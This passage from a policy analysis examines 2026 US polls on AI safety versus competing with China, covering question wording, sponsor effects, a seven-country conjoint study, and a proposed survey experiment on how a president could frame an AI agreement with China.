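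| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Compulsory safety and security standards | No regulation, with users responsible for illegal acts | 78% to 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ending 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Making sure AI is safe and responsible | Staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |

Republicans in the Change Research survey were less enthusiastic about regulation, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good, and 13% said it would be bad.

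### Why the same people can want both

The headline results from RAND and Reuters/Ipsos do not contradict each other. If the same people had answered both questions, with 72% calling leadership important and 73% putting safety first, at least 45% would have done both (72 + 73 − 100 = 45). This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because the two samples were different and more than a year apart.

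When a poll asks people to rate goals separately, they can rate all of them as important. Someone who would give human control a 9 and American leadership a 7 will tell one pollster that leadership is important and another that safety comes first, without changing their mind. Swartz found both views in Change Research's own surveys. In March 2025, a majority of voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive.

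Some people may also doubt that rules would make the country lose its lead. Change Research told voters only that China might take the lead, so a voter could choose stricter rules while expecting the country to stay ahead. This is a weakness of such questions, because a president who signs a limit will face opponents who say the loss is certain.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that the public thinks America must develop AI faster than China but also wants development to slow down. This is close to what Amodei had proposed that week.

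### Change the alternative and the answer moves

The RAND and Reuters/Ipsos questions show the clearest contrast. When RAND asked people to rate American leadership by itself, 72% put it above the middle of the scale. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to weigh staying ahead against developing AI safely, 23% chose staying ahead and 73% chose safe development. Presidents who oppose limits and presidents who want them could therefore each cite one of these results and describe public opinion accurately.

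Those two surveys differed in date and method as well as in wording. The AI Policy Institute removed most of these differences by offering the same people the same ban on local data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, against two different alternatives. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules. Support fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI had to meet safety and other standards.

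A leader can choose what to compare an agreement with, as Kennedy did when he compared the test ban with an unlimited arms race. An agreement to slow AI down will look better compared with an uncontrolled race than with domestic testing without a deal with China.

The institute's survey also offers limited evidence on presenting safety as a matter of national security. Compulsory safety testing before release had the support of 71% of voters, including 72% in each party. National security testing of the most capable models had the support of 59%, including 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. The proposals differed in substance as well as wording, so the drop does not cleanly measure the effect of framing. But the results do not suggest that safety needs the language of security to win over Republicans, who supported the plainer version at least as much.

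### Who wrote the questions

The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger rules for advanced AI, wrote the question with the most lopsided result in the table. The cautious option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the alternative placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people, even among opponents of regulation, would defend the second position in those terms. The institute also used volunteers from online panels, but it published the full wording of its questions, so readers can judge them.

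Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported in March on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition representing musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens. The campaign found that AI rules and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology. It also called AI a "vote-moving issue", though it has an interest in persuading politicians of this.

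Sponsors with less at stake found the same general pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March. The survey found that 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% of respondents thought it had done too much. Who sponsors a poll therefore affects the size of the majority but not the direction of opinion, so politicians should discount the largest figures.

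### Most Americans do not think they are ahead

Few Americans seem to share Bessent's premise that the United States is ahead in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was, while 18% thought the two were about equal and a third were not sure. Republicans also named China more often than the United States, by 30% to 17%. ChinaTalk, by contrast, put the United States about six months ahead.

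This view is old and may be a misunderstanding. When Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate each country separately, 46% rated American AI research above average or the best in the world, and 52% rated China's that highly.

An official who uses a lead in AI to make a concession look safe must first convince people that the lead exists. Some listeners may believe the official and relax. Others may think the government is boasting, or agree with Trump that a country in the lead should not share anything. Pew's figures show only that most people are not already convinced of the lead.

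### Choosing between whole policies

One way to reduce the influence of a single phrase is to make people choose between complete policies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random. Each policy aimed at either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level.

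Across the seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it aimed at safety. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The effect of safety looks smaller than in the polls partly because of the method. If the researchers assigned the features independently, both policies had the same aim in about half the pairs, so aim could not decide the choice. The 12 points would then come entirely from the other half, where people would have chosen safety by about 62% to 38%. That is a clear preference, but a weaker one than the 73% to 23% that Reuters/Ipsos found in the United States.

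Respondents in the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that they put safety first. They did favour regulating AI in general, as strongly as people in almost any other country surveyed.

People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. So voters who support AI safety measures, such as government testing of American models, may not support a deal with Beijing. In June the AI Policy Institute found that only 55% favoured coordinating standards even with allies, while 71% favoured compulsory testing.

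None of the 2026 polls described here included a question about whether China would keep an agreement, although fear of cheating was the main objection opponents of a test ban gave pollsters in 1963.

### Voters are only one of the audiences

People can support a rule in a survey without basing their vote on it. A leader loses an election over a rule only if enough people care about it more than about prices, immigration or their party. AI had not reached that point by the autumn of 2026. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, but that his opponents had gained little from it. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% named the Democrats, 21% named the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Levendusky, commenting on the Annenberg survey, thought either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach. He said concern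 about AI was unusually bipartisan, which also means that few voters can yet use the issue to choose between the parties.

Judging by these numbers, a president considering restraint probably has little to fear from ordinary voters, but may face danger from other people. Kennedy had a public majority for a test ban in July 1963 and still had to win over the Joint Chiefs and the Senate. Donors, executives and officials can punish a limit on AI without persuading the public, as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz tried to do in California in 2024. The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements, although voters in an AI Policy Institute poll favored compulsory government reviews of the most capable models by 65% to 22%. Trump may agree with the companies, but he has evidently not felt forced to follow the majority.

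Lundgren and Tallberg found a small sign of the same divide. Respondents with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other respondents. Their backgrounds are closer to those of legislators and donors, though very few are either.

### The experiment nobody in this group has run

None of these studies compares different ways for a leader to present the same AI concession. The crisis experiments vary the leader's explanation but are about troops. The AI experiments vary news articles or the policy itself, and the poll questions change from one survey to the next.

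The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. All respondents could read that the president and China's leader have agreed to bar companies in both countries from releasing a more powerful model until outside inspectors have tested it for three months. One group would read only these terms, and each of the other groups would also read one sentence from the president.

| Version | What the president adds |
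|---|---|
| Lead | "We can afford this because we are ahead." |
| National interest | "A race without limits would make Americans less safe." |
| Trust | "The world will buy the AI that it can trust." |
| New information | "Recent tests have shown us dangers we did not know about." |
| Responsibility | "The countries that build this technology have a duty to control it." |

Half of each group should also read a reply from an opponent who says the president has given away America's advantage, because wording that works only when nobody answers it is of little use in politics. The researchers could also vary the president's reputation, since Mattes and Weeks found that hawks can cooperate more easily. Another version could have the Chinese government respond with either respect or a boast, to test whether Quek's result applies to AI.

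The study would need to be larger than most. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected approval rate and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. With approval near 50% and a difference of 5 points, each group needs about 1,600 people, or 9,600 for all six. Levy and colleagues had about 370 in each group, enough to detect a difference of around 10 points. Finding out whether the opponent's reply cancels a 5-point gain would take roughly four times as many people again.

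Even with a large sample, the results would be hard to interpret, because respondents who read that America is ahead may infer that the inspections will hurt China more, and approve for that reason. To test whether the sentence has any other effect, researchers would have to state in every version how long each country's companies expect the delay to set them back.

Researchers should measure more than approval. They could also ask what else respondents would demand before supporting the agreement, such as tighter chip controls or more money for military AI. If the president's sentence reduced those demands, it would help a president avoid the kind of concessions that Kennedy and Obama made in the Senate. Congressional staff would be worth asking too, even in a much smaller study, because they help decide what concessions a president has to make.
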